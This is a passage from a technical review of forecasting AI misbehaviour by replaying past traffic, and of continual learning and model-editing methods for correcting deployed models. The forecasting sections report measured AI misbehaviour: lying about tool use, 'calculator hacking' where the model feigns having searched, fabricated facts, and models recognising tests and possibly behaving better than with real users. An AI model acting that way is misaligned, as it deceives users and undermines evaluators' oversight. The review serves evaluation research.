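where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of misbehaving replies among the N that the researchers checked. A low score means that the forecast made the actual count unsurprising. An error of the same proportion costs about ten times as much for a behaviour that is ten times as common, so a few frequent behaviours dominate the average. The simulation's large advantage on lying about tools and its large disadvantage on fabricated facts almost cancelled out. Calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining difference, and without it the two methods would have been nearly level.

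The comparison also depended on a single figure. Williams and colleagues publicly recorded their hypotheses and scoring rules before GPT-5.4's release. They improved the simulation after the release but fixed the new forecasts before looking at the results. The simulation did slightly better on average than the previous model's rates, though the difference could easily have been chance. The researchers then found they had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, and correcting this put the simulation slightly behind. They also corrected an error in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the results, so they don't treat the simulation's advantage over those forecasts as confirmed.

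The simulation was a better forecast than the previous model's rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is partly true by construction, since a forecast of no change has to be wrong by at least that factor in the first group. The broadband company wouldn't know before a release which topics would change that much, but it could reasonably start from the old model's error rate for each topic and use a replay to look for large changes. OpenAI used its early forecasts in much this way, mainly to check for serious deterioration, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model.

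### A changed stream or an unfaithful replay

The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

A replay can go wrong in two ways. Users may ask the new model different things, or the test setup may differ from the live service. Williams and colleagues separated these by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on prefixes from its own deployment. If F is the original forecast, S is the rate in this second simulation and A is the actual rate, then

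F / A = (F / S) · (S / A)

F and S come from the same model in the same test setup, so F / S measures the effect of the changed prefixes. S and A come from the same model and the same period of traffic, so S / A measures the effect of the setup. The two effects can partly cancel. If F is 20, S is 40 and A is 30, the changed prefixes alone would put the forecast off by a factor of 2, but the effect of the setup reduces the error to a factor of 1.5.

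Most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking, came from flaws in the setup. With a perfect setup, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since corrected.

Tools are harder to reproduce. A web search may return something different a month later, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For coding tasks, OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools' responses. It gave this model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some services. A third model tried to tell the real continuation of each task from the simulated one. It mistook the simulation for the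 real continuation 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The broadband company can replay questions much more easily because its closed-book model uses no tools. An open-book help desk would need to keep dated copies of its help pages, because replaying March questions with April's pages would test the model on documents it didn't have in March.

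A company can also reduce the effect of a faulty setup by running both the old and new models through it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicts changes by comparing simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, both run on GPT-5.5's conversations. If the setup makes both models look 30% too safe, the ratio between them is still correct. By then the typical setup error had fallen to a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for the other misbehaviour. However, OpenAI had changed its software so much that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. To check its forecasts, a company has to keep the old measuring procedure until it can use it again after the release.

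Changed prefixes may have a larger effect in other services. The GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 conversations came from the same product, and the first set ended in January, shortly before the second began in March. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method can handle a sudden change in what a model can do. The broadband company's new router is that kind of change, because last year's questions would not include it.

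### Which weeks to sample

For most of the forecasts, the researchers sampled conversations from the previous model's whole time in service. They later found that rates of misbehaviour varied considerably from week to week under the same model. This variation was greater than the change from one model to the next for the median category, but smaller for the categories that varied most.

This comparison doesn't show that users' questions caused the variation. OpenAI also changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) and made other adjustments while the models were in use. Chance probably contributed too. The 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations span about seven weeks, roughly 27,000 a week. A behaviour that occurs 5 times per 100,000 conversations would appear once or twice in a week's sample, so its measured rate could double or fall to zero by chance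 alone.

Even so, the researchers suggest sampling the most recent weeks. This fits the finding of Thomas and colleagues that a model's latest score usually predicts its next score better than its long-run average does. The broadband company should also record the date of every change to its model's instructions, or it may mistake the effect of a new instruction for a change in what customers ask.

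Forecasts were worse when the traffic was much older. Williams and colleagues had each new model write the last reply in 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. Predictions from WildChat of which of two models would misbehave less in a given category were still correct 63.9% of the time.

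Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that forecasts from WildChat had far larger errors for six categories than for the rest. They associate those six with longer tasks and tool use. Two of the six, fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty, are the closest of all the categories to wrong answers. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

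### From misbehaviour to wrong answers

Even those two categories don't measure whether an answer is correct. A reply counts as a fabricated fact if the model presents something as true after indicating in its written reasoning that it is not. If the help-desk model wrongly answers that a payment is due on the 1st because its training data contained that date, the reply does not count as a fabricated fact.

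Wrong answers should be easier to forecast in one respect, because they can be much more common than fabricated facts. Fabricated facts appeared in about 0.3% of GPT-5.4's replies, or about three in a sample of 1,000. If a help desk gets 10% of its questions wrong, the same sample would contain about 100 errors, so the company would not need hundreds of thousands of conversations to make a forecast.

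Grading is harder, though, because a grader can usually recognise abuse from the conversation alone but can't recognise an outdated payment date unless somebody has given it the new one. The balance between the two sources of error could also differ. A model may lie about its tools in conversations on many subjects, while its wrong answers may be concentrated in a new topic such as the router. A change in the questions could then matter much more than it did in OpenAI's study.

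OpenAI tests for factual errors on conversations that users have flagged for them, which it describes as unrepresentative of its traffic. In these conversations, according to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its replies were only 3% less likely to contain an error. The newer model made more claims per reply, so it had more chances to get something wrong. Before comparing two versions of its model, the broadband company would need to decide whether to count wrong claims or replies that contain an error.

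In conversations where users had flagged errors, GPT-5.6 Sol repeated those errors much less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors overall. Some of the flagged errors would probably have disappeared even if the old model had answered again.

### A test that matches a company's own traffic

A company much smaller than OpenAI can also build tests from its own traffic. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes how T-Tech did this for a language model that serves more than 200 internal applications. They drew the test from about 100,000 queries made in one month, the length of the company's production cycle.

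Many of these queries came from templates, with only a name or a number changed, so a random sample contained many near-copies, though it matched the traffic almost perfectly. Choosing the most varied queries removed the near-copies but badly distorted each application's share. Tsymboi and colleagues grouped queries by template and gave each template a number of places proportional to the square root of its traffic, then filled those places with queries that differed from one another as much as possible. The resulting test was as varied as the one chosen purely for variety and much closer to the real traffic, though not as close as the random sample.

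The square root gives rare templates extra weight, so the plain average on such a test doesn't estimate the error rate in service. Suppose one template produces 10,000 queries a month and another 100. The first gets ten times as many test questions, although it has a hundred times the traffic. If the model gets 5% of the first kind wrong and 40% of the second, it will get 8.2% of the test wrong but only 5.3% of the real queries. The company can recover the 5.3% figure by weighting each template's result by its share of the traffic.

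T-Tech also had to establish the correct answers. About 63% of the traffic was text classification and information extraction, and most of these tasks have a definite answer. Another language model wrote the reference answers, and human annotators accepted 97.7% of the classification answers and 85.2% of the extraction answers without changes. For open-ended tasks such as summaries, a judging model compared pairs of replies, usually with a checklist for each query. Matching the method to the task raised the judge's agreement with human experts from 0.62 to 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

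Tsymboi and colleagues used past failures to decide what to improve. They analysed errors from the live service and found that 37.9% involved formatting or failure to follow instructions, so they trained the model on following instructions. They then measured progress on the test drawn from the traffic and on tests of particular skills. The broadband company could likewise use complaints to decide what to fix and a sample of ordinary questions to check whether the fix reduced errors overall. It would still have to compare the test results with errors after release, as OpenAI did, to find out how well the tests predict those errors.

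### Failures too rare to sample

Ordinary traffic is a poor place to look for rare failures. If a failure occurs with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

A replay of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million. A 95% chance would take about 30 million conversations. In its experiments, OpenAI did not expect the simulation to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

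Suppose the help-desk model wrongly tells customers, once in every 20,000 questions, that their fibre phone will still reach the emergency services during a power cut. The company receives 1,000 questions a week, so replaying a quarter's traffic would have slightly less than an even chance of including the mistake. Staff could write 30 questions about power cuts in a morning and probably find it the same day. They wouldn't learn how often customers receive the wrong answer, but one case could be serious enough to stop the release.

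OpenAI still uses hard prompts for this reason. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of how the model handles conversations that suggest self-harm or planned violence, including some in which no single message reveals the danger. The company warns that results on difficult cases for younger users do not estimate how often such behaviour occurs in typical use.

Scores on a hard set need checking as well. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on the hard prompts about hate, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated and found that the score reflected requests to translate hateful text, and its rules allow such translations.

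Questions written by staff may also look like a test, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a customer. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classed at least 98.9% of the examples from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of simulated ones. Taking hard questions from real conversations reduces this problem.

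Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could oversample riskier conversations and then correct for this with weights, as in the audit of flagged questions described earlier. That would make rare failures easier to find, as long as some logged conversation could trigger them. If only a new product or feature can cause the failure, staff have to write the questions themselves.

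## A simulated error stream for question answering

A company goes through each week only once, so it can't find out how its model would have done with another updating method. Researchers can compare methods by building an artificial stream of questions and running it from the start for each one. Lin and colleagues did this in 2022 for extractive question answering, in which the model copies its answer from a passage.

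The problem is called continual model refinement. After each episode t, an update method takes the model in service, f_(t−1), and its errors, E_t, and returns a new model, f_t, for the next episode. The new model should correct the known errors, keep the old model's correct answers and do better on future questions.

### From separate tasks to a mixed stream

In most earlier continual learning experiments, a model learned one task after another, like the pairs of handwritten digits in the first section. Each new task completely replaced the last, old tasks never came back, and the model trained on all the examples, including those it would have got right without training. At a help desk, new kinds of questions arrive alongside old ones, earlier topics come back, and the model trains only on the questions it got wrong.

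Caccia, Rodríguez and colleagues (2020), in *Online Fast Adaptation and Knowledge Accumulation (OSAKA)*, came closer to real use. They trained a model on one body of data before release, then gave it a stream of data that depends on a hidden context, such as which alphabet the characters in an image come from. At each step the context stays the same with probability α. Otherwise it switches to another context, possibly one the model has seen before, and nothing in the stream marks the change. A context lasts 1 / (1 − α) steps on average, which is 50 steps at α = 0.98 and 10 at α = 0.90, the two values they tested.

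Caccia and colleagues also scored models by their average accuracy over the whole stream, whereas the usual practice is to test the finished model on every task it has seen. A model can therefore forget a task that hardly ever returns, and its score will barely drop.

In OSAKA, the same input can have different correct answers in different contexts, just as a question about the broadband company's payment date has a new answer once the date changes. One stream mixed two tasks, naming the character in an image and naming its font. At α = 0.98, a method that learned a starting point before release and adapted from it each time got 90.3% on characters from the familiar alphabet but 37.9% on fonts, where guessing among four options gets 25%. A method that also kept revising its starting point got 93.4% on those characters and 72.0% on fonts.

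OSAKA's experiments use images and small networks, and each step of the stream has a single context. Lin and colleagues wanted several kinds of question in every episode and wanted the model to learn from its own errors.

### Building the stream

The upstream data is SQuAD, and the new questions come from other datasets in the MRQA collection. Lin and colleagues count five of these datasets but name only Natural Questions, HotpotQA, SearchQA and TriviaQA. The fifth is probably NewsQA, because they cite the NewsQA paper for TriviaQA.

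The standard stream has 100 episodes of b = 64 questions, and three settings control the mixture. The first, α, makes the upstream questions die away, and has nothing to do with OSAKA's α. Episode t contains

b · α^(t−1)

upstream questions, rounded down. One of the new datasets is the episode's main source, and it supplies a share γ of the remaining questions, again rounded down. The other new datasets supply the rest. The third setting, β, is the chance that the next episode keeps the same main source.

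With the standard values α = 0.9 and γ = 0.8, episode 10 has 24 upstream questions (64 · 0.9⁹ ≈ 24.8, rounded down). Of the other 40 questions, 32 come from the main source and 8 from the others.

| Episode | Upstream | Main new source | Other new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 57 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 24 | 32 | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| 41 onwards | 0 | 51 | 13 |

Over the whole stream, 612 of the 6,400 questions are upstream ones.

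The algorithm switches the main source with probability 1 − β, so β is the chance that the main source stays the same. Lin and colleagues call β "the transition probability", which can easily be misread as the chance of a change. At the standard value of 0.5, a main source lasts two episodes on average. At 0.9 it lasts ten on average, and at 0.1 it nearly always changes after one episode.

Upstream questions make up a smaller share of the errors than of the queries, because the released model answers about 80% of them correctly but only 31% of new questions. In episode 10, 38% of the queries are upstream questions. If nobody updates the model, they will produce about 5 errors and the new questions 27 or 28, so only about 15% of the errors will be upstream. Each update also changes which errors the model makes later, so two methods can receive the same 6,400 questions and train on quite different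 ones.

### Five scores

Lin and colleagues score each method in five ways:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Error-fixing rate | Accuracy of the new model f_t on E_t, the errors it has just trained on |
| Upstream knowledge retention | Accuracy of f_t on the upstream data D |
| Online knowledge retention | Accuracy of f_t on all questions from earlier episodes |
| Cumulative success rate | Share of earlier questions that the model in service answered correctly when they arrived |
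| Knowledge generalization | Accuracy of f_t on held-out questions from the same sources as the stream |

Suppose the help-desk model gives a wrong answer about the router in week 3 and an update corrects it. The question permanently counts as a failure in the cumulative success rate, because a customer received the wrong answer, but it counts as a success in online retention as long as the model keeps answering it correctly.

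Only the cumulative success rate and the held-out score measure performance on questions the model could not have trained on. The error-fixing rate is measured on training examples, and it isn't comparable across methods because each method has its own errors to fix. Lin and colleagues leave it out of their overall score, which is the plain average of the other four metrics.

### Ways of limiting forgetting

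The simplest update method, continual fine-tuning, trains the current model only on the latest errors. Lin and colleagues tried several settings and chose 20 passes over each episode's errors. Training reduces the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability.

Regularisation methods add a penalty for changing the model:

total loss = loss on the errors + λ · penalty

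The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. In L2 regularisation, the penalty is the sum of the squared changes to all the parameters,

Σ (θ_i,new − θ_i,old)²

so moving any parameter by a given amount costs the same. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, makes some changes more expensive than others:

½ · Σ F_i · (θ_i,new − θ_i,old)²

Here F_i is an estimate, based on earlier training examples, of how strongly the model's predictions depend on parameter i. If one parameter has F = 10 and another has F = 0.1, moving each by 0.2 adds penalties of 0.2 and 0.002, respectively. Training therefore tends to learn the new answers by changing the second parameter more than the first. Lin and colleagues keep a running total of these estimates so that the computation doesn't grow with every update.

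In experience replay, the update mixes the new errors with 32 stored examples picked at random. Lin and colleagues keep separate stores for the upstream data and past errors, because the upstream data is so much larger that errors would make up very little of a shared store.

Maximally interfered replay (MIR) tries to pick the stored examples on which the coming update would raise the model's loss most. It makes a trial update on the new errors, measures how much the loss rose on each example in a random pool of, say, 256 stored examples, and replays the 32 with the largest rise. MaxLoss, a variant by Lin and colleagues, ranks the pool by the loss after the trial update, regardless of the loss before it.

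Suppose a trial update on router errors raises the loss on a stored password question from 0.2 to 1.5, and on a stored question about phone use abroad from 2.0 to 2.2. MIR selects the password question because its loss rose more, while MaxLoss selects the phone question, whose final loss is higher but which the model probably answered badly even before the update. Both methods take more compute than random replay because they need the trial update.

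### What a hundred updates did

All the online methods updated the model after every episode. At the end of the standard stream, the scores were:

| Method | Upstream retention | Online retention | Cumulative success | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 80.3% | 36.1% | 35.4% | 31.3% |
| Continual fine-tuning | 66.2% | 77.7% | 53.5% | 48.9% |
| L2 regularisation | 71.1% | 83.6% | 54.5% | 51.2% |
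| EWC | 68.6% | 85.7% | 53.7% | 53.3% |
| Experience replay | 78.1% | 86.5% | 55.3% | 52.7% |
| MaxLoss (pool of 1,024) | 80.7% | 91.0% | 55.9% | 50.8% |
| MIR (pool of 256) | 79.5% | 90.4% | 55.9% | 51.3% |
| MIR with L2 | 79.5% | 90.0% | 57.5% | 52.7% |

The replay methods in the table replay old examples after every episode.

Plain fine-tuning, like most of the other methods, immediately fixed 97% of each episode's errors. Its success on new questions rose much less, since a model can learn the answer to one question without learning to answer others like it. Out of 6,400 questions, the unchanged model answered about 2,270 correctly, fine-tuning about 3,420, and MIR with L2, the best method, about 3,680. Fine-tuning alone achieved more than four fifths of the best method's gain, so most of the benefit came from updating the model at all.

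Fine-tuning reduced accuracy on old material from 80.3% to 66.2%. The model also lost some of its own corrections. Its accuracy on questions from earlier episodes averaged 83.9% over the stream but had dropped to 77.7% by the end. Regularisation mainly protected what the model had learned during the stream, while replay also protected upstream knowledge.

Some of the differences between methods are too small to trust. For a model that never changes, online retention and cumulative success should be equal at the end, because the same model gave all the answers. The table has 36.1% and 35.4% because Lin and colleagues measured retention on a sample of the earlier questions. They describe 40 runs of each method, on eight test streams with five random seeds, but the final retention scores of all the online methods are whole multiples of 1/512, which suggests that each score was calculated from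 only 512 answers. A score of 80% on 512 independent questions has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. Fine-tuning's loss of 14 points is much larger than that, but MaxLoss's advantage of 0.4 points over the unchanged model is a difference of two questions.

The same caution applies to the results for pool size. With a pool of 1,024 instead of 256, MaxLoss's overall score rose from 68.3% to 69.6%, while MIR's fell from 69.3% to 68.1%. Lin and colleagues conclude that MIR's ranking is less stable. They may be right, but changes of about one point are weak evidence.

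They tried combining MIR with L2 regularisation after noticing that models updated by different methods gave increasingly different answers to the same questions. Replay models differed most from the rest, so replay and regularisation seemed to be preserving different things. The combination had the best cumulative success rate, 1.5 points above MIR alone.

### Streams with other settings

Lin and colleagues tuned each method on 32 practice streams with the same α, β and γ as the test streams. A company can't do this, because it doesn't know how next year's questions will shift. To see whether the tuned methods would still work, they changed β or γ and measured each method's gain in overall score over the unchanged model. In this comparison, the replay methods replayed old examples only after every third episode. The gains in percentage points were:

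| Stream | Fine-tuning | EWC | Random replay | MaxLoss | MIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (β = 0.5, γ = 0.8) | 15.8 | 19.5 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 21.6 |
| β = 0.1 | 23.4 | 24.1 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 26.0 |
| β = 0.9 | 18.6 | 19.4 | 20.8 | 19.5 | 20.6 |
| γ = 0.5 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 22.0 | 23.0 | 22.0 |
| γ = 0.2 | 17.4 | 16.2 | 19.2 | 20.6 | 19.5 |

Every replay method beat plain fine-tuning in every stream. The best of them led by 5.8 points on the standard stream but by only 2.2 to 3.2 points on the others. Part of the 5.8-point lead probably came from tuning the methods for streams like the standard one. MIR came first on the standard stream, random replay when β changed, and MaxLoss when γ changed. EWC did worse than plain fine-tuning at γ = 0.2, where most of the new questions come from outside the main source.

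A company that knows little about its future questions therefore has good reason to replay old examples, but little reason to choose them in an elaborate way.

### One update at the end

For comparison, Lin and colleagues also left the released model unchanged for all 100 episodes, then trained it once on all the errors it had made and some of the upstream data. This model answered 56.2% of the held-out questions correctly, compared with 53.3% for EWC, the best online method on these questions. It also retained its upstream knowledge, scoring 83.8% on that measure.

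Its cumulative success rate of 93.8% is far higher than any other, but doesn't predict success in deployment, because the model had just trained on the errors it was then tested on. Those errors made up about 65% of the stream. The project's website, CMR's *Evaluation Protocol & Analysis*, describes this procedure as "not an online learning method". While the stream was running, users would have received answers from the unchanged model, which got 35.4% right.

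Waiting also gave the single update more errors to train on. The unchanged model made about 4,100 errors, while the model updated with EWC made about 3,000 because it was improving. Some of the single update's advantage on held-out questions may come from the extra 1,100 examples, and some from training on all the sources together instead of one episode at a time.

By the end of the stream, waiting had produced about 1,170 fewer correct answers than EWC. Waiting gave a better final model, but its advantage would be fewer than two correct answers per episode of 64 questions. Making up the shortfall would take more than 600 further episodes, assuming that neither model changed and the mixture of questions stayed the same. A company could also update the model as errors arrive and periodically retrain it on the accumulated errors.

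These results leave open how often the company should update. Lin and colleagues found that replaying old examples after every episode generally worked better than replaying them after every third one. But they updated the model after every episode in both cases, so the comparison doesn't show whether ten large updates would have done better than a hundred small ones.

### Where the simulation departs from a help desk

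The simulated stream no longer contains any upstream questions by episode 41. After that, a model could forget everything it learned from SQuAD without affecting its cumulative success rate, though its overall score would still fall. The broadband company, by contrast, will keep getting familiar questions, such as those about forgotten passwords.

The final scores give a rough idea of how much this matters. If a share u of the traffic stays upstream and the rest resembles the held-out questions, a model's expected accuracy is

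u · (upstream retention) + (1 − u) · (held-out score)

In the July example from the first section, 60% of the help desk's questions concern last year's topics, so u = 0.6. The formula then gives 60.7% for the unchanged model, 59.3% for plain fine-tuning and 68.8% for MIR with L2. Fine-tuning on errors alone would have been slightly worse than doing nothing, as it is whenever u is above about 0.56. The calculation probably underestimates fine-tuning, because a stream with more upstream questions would also supply more upstream errors to train on. Even so, the cumulative success rate may be a poor guide for a company whose old topics remain popular, because fine-tuning did nearly as well on it as the methods with protection.

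New material also arrives differently in the simulation. Every new dataset can supply questions from the second episode onward, and within a few weeks the model will have made errors on all of the datasets. No new topic first appears late in the stream, as it would if a router went on sale in week 60. Each question also comes with its own passage and keeps the same correct answer throughout, so the simulation does not penalize a method that makes old answers hard to overwrite.

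Using datasets in place of users may have made the errors easier to fix. Each dataset has its own conventions about what counts as an answer, and these differences explained many of the apparent errors that Kamath and colleagues examined. Some of the gain from fine-tuning could come from learning how long each dataset's answers tend to be, an improvement that a help desk's customers would hardly notice.

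The model, BART-base, was small even by 2022 standards. Lin and colleagues chose it so that they could tune and run many methods. In preliminary tests, the larger version took about five times as long and gave similar general findings.

Finally, the update method receives every error, with its correct answer, before the next episode begins. Lin and colleagues justify the error stream on the grounds that companies usually annotate only the mistakes that people report, but their simulation treats all mistakes as reported. A help desk hears about only some of its errors, often after a delay.

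### When most errors go uncorrected

Grassi (2026), in *OCRR*, varied the share of a classifier's errors that were corrected. The task was to sort customers' messages to a bank into 77 kinds of request. The classifier was first trained on 67 kinds, and messages of the other ten then arrived in a stream. It received the right label after all of its wrong predictions, half of them or a tenth of them.

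A simple classifier that took one small training step per correction ended with 54.4% accuracy on the ten new kinds of message when every error was corrected, and a version with EWC reached 40.5%. Both scored zero when a tenth of errors were corrected. Grassi's own method stores each corrected message and classifies a new one by a vote among the five most similar stored messages. Its accuracy on the new kinds was 88.7% with every error corrected and 65.5% with a tenth corrected. It kept its accuracy on the original 67 kinds, since adding a message to the store doesn't change any parameters.

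The zeros don't show that training on a tenth of the errors can't work. The ten new kinds have about 1,300 training messages, so correcting a tenth of the errors supplies at most about 130 corrections. Even when the simple classifier received every correction, it needed 841 to reach 10% accuracy. Making 20 passes over each batch of errors, as Lin and colleagues did, would have taught it more from the same corrections, but with a greater risk of forgetting.

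The experiment also leaves out errors at random, whereas customers may report errors on some topics far less often than on others. Grassi tested his own method against the others only on classification, and a vote among stored labels can't by itself produce an answer to a new question.

### Replay and forgetting in larger models

Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, studied replay in models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters. They collected questions that a model had answered wrongly and corrected the errors one after another. In one case, correcting an answer to a question about research methods unexpectedly made the model stop recognizing that two questions about losing weight quickly meant the same thing.

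They trained a small program to forecast which upstream examples a correction would damage. It converts the correction and each stored example into lists of numbers, compares the lists, and also takes into account how often earlier corrections damaged that example. The updates then replay the examples it expects the model to forget. For the smallest and largest models, the relative loss of upstream accuracy was:

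| Examples replayed | BART0 (400 million) | FLAN-T5 (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 4.4% |
| Random | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| Chosen by MIR | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Chosen by the forecast | 1.6% | 0.1% |

MIR again did only slightly better than random choice. Jin and Ren suggest that its pool is too small a sample of a large store in which only 1% to 10% of examples are damaged. If Lin and colleagues' store was similar, a pool of 256 would have contained between 3 and 26 damaged examples, too few to fill the 32 places. The forecast can search the whole store because it doesn't have to run the language model on every example.

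The experiment simplifies the stream, however. All the errors come from the original model, so a correction can't prevent a later error or cause a new one, and the mix of questions doesn't change over time.

*StreamBench* (2024) tested language models on streams of inputs with feedback and found that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash still improved over the stream. For this result, the method put earlier items from the stream into the prompt as examples and did not change the models' parameters. Reshuffling the stream left the ranking of methods mostly the same. But a shuffled stream has no shift over time, so this is weaker evidence of robustness than Lin and colleagues' tests with different values of β and γ.

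Newer training methods may also cause less forgetting. According to *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers it produces itself, changes the model's earlier behaviour less than training it to imitate answers supplied from outside. All the updates in Lin and colleagues' simulation imitate supplied answers, so their figures may overstate the forgetting a company would see with a current method.

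*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight update methods on the language model Qwen3-8B, and its tests included facts that change. One experiment updated the model on three unrelated subjects in sequence: software tool use, financial reports and biology. Automatically rewriting the instructions in the prompt quickly improved the model's answers on finance, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. Only one method left performance on all three subjects at or above its starting level. It trained the model on new examples while pulling its answers towards those of its previous version.

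Another experiment used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. Methods that pull a model towards its earlier answers had trouble replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning worked better, though it was sensitive to errors in the rewards. For the broadband company, a method that preserves the answers about passwords may also preserve the old payment date. L2 regularisation and EWC probably carry the same risk, because their penalties don't depend on whether an old answer is still true.

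The Qwen experiments go through fixed stages and supply examples whether or not the model gets them wrong, so they don't reproduce an error stream. The survey *Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2024) uses the term "continual model refinement" for methods that apply a series of small corrections to a language model. Many of these methods store the corrections separately and use them only for similar questions. The survey describes refinement of large models as still an open problem.

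## Correcting a live model from individual errors

When a customer reports that the help-desk model gave the wrong payment date, the broadband company may not want to wait for the next retraining to fix the answer. It could instead make a model edit, a small change that corrects one answer or a few. Some editing methods store each correction outside the model, and others write it into the model's parameters.

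A good edit corrects the model's answer to the reported question and to other wordings of it, without changing its answers to unrelated questions. A live model will need many edits, so most recent studies make them one after another on the same model and check whether the earlier ones last.

### How GRACE stores a correction

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method for fixing errors as they arrive. A language model passes each question through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. GRACE adds a store of corrections, called a codebook, to one of these layers and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged.

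Suppose the help-desk model still answers "the 1st" to "When is my payment due?". GRACE creates an entry with three parts:

- The key is the list of numbers that reaches the chosen layer when the model reads this question.
- The value is a list that replaces the layer's output. It starts out random, and 100 small training steps adjust it until the remaining layers produce "the 15th".
- The radius sets how close another question must come to the key to receive the same value.

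For every later question, GRACE finds the nearest key and its distance d:

layer's output = stored value, if d < radius

layer's output = usual output, otherwise

When another error arrives, GRACE measures its distance from the nearest key. If that distance is greater than the key's radius plus the default radius for new entries, GRACE adds an entry for the error. If the distance is smaller and the correct answer is the same, GRACE increases the existing entry's radius by the default radius. If the distance is smaller but the correct answer is different, GRACE adds a new entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys.

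Suppose the default radius is 1. A customer asks "What day do you take my money?", which is 1.5 from the payment key, and the model again answers "the 1st". The correct answer is still "the 15th", so GRACE increases the key's radius to 2. Another customer then asks "When is my first payment due?" The correct answer is the day the line goes live, but the question is 1.2 from the key, within the larger radius, so the model now wrongly answers "the 15th". After a complaint, GRACE gives this question its own key and sets both radii to 0.6.

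That repairs the answer about first payments but undoes an earlier repair. The question about taking money, at a distance of 1.5, is now outside the payment key's radius. It will get either the model's original answer or, if it is close to the new key, the answer about first payments, and both are wrong. The company should therefore retest old corrections after adding new ones, even though the model's parameters haven't changed. It can at least inspect the codebook and delete any entry that causes errors.

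### What GRACE's tests covered

Hartvigsen and colleagues first edited a closed-book model with 60 million parameters. They made 1,000 edits with questions from zsRE, a collection that asks for one fact at a time and includes several wordings of each question. They then measured F1 on the edited questions and on questions from the model's original test set:

| Method | Original test questions | Edited questions |
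|---|---|---|
| No edits | 72 | 31 |
| Fine-tuning on each error | 56 | 82 |
| Periodic retraining on all past edits | 27 | 99 |
| GRACE | 69 | 96 |

GRACE needed only 137 keys for the 1,000 edits. Each key leads to one answer, so the edits involved at most 137 different answers, and the test was probably easier than 1,000 unrelated corrections would be. Another experiment replaced false sentences in biographies written by a language model. Nearly every correction was different, and GRACE needed 1,341 keys for 1,392 edits.

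The experiment closest to a changing stream used a classifier that sorts US Supreme Court documents into 11 topics. The rules for assigning topics changed over the decades, and Hartvigsen and colleagues added changes of their own. The classifier was 99% accurate on older cases but 55% accurate on later ones. After 381 edits with GRACE, it was 82% accurate on the edited cases, but its accuracy on older cases had fallen to 81%. Because GRACE doesn't change the model's parameters, the loss must come from old documents that fell within the radius of a correction.

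The choice of layer and radius largely determines whether a correction also works for other wordings of the question. In a run of 3,000 zsRE edits, Hartvigsen and colleagues held out some wordings of each question. Performance on the held-out wordings rose as edits accumulated, especially with the codebook at a middle layer. At a late layer, the edits hardly generalised. A larger radius helped with new wordings but interfered more with other questions.

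GRACE also corrects each answer in isolation. If an edit changes the model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID, its answer about the second-to-last pandemic stays the same. Similarly, correcting the answer to "When is my payment due?" may not help a customer who asks whether the payment will go out before payday on the 10th.

The model took 1.32 times as long to answer when the codebook held about 4,500 entries. Hartvigsen and colleagues propose using GRACE for "crucial spot-fixes between bigger retraining efforts". The broadband company could correct the payment date the same day and add the new answer to its training data for the next full update.

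### Writing corrections into the parameters

Other methods change the model's parameters directly. Part of each layer is a table of numbers, W, that turns an input list k into an output list v. To make k produce a new output, the simplest method changes the table to

W′ = W + (v_new − v_old) · kᵀ / ‖k‖²

where ‖k‖ is the length of k. The output for any other input k′ then changes by

(v_new − v_old) · (k · k′) / ‖k‖²

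The product k · k′ measures how much the two inputs overlap. A new wording of the payment question overlaps strongly with the original and receives most of the correction, so no one has to choose a radius. A question about passwords may overlap by only a hundredth, but the effects of thousands of edits can add up to a large disturbance.

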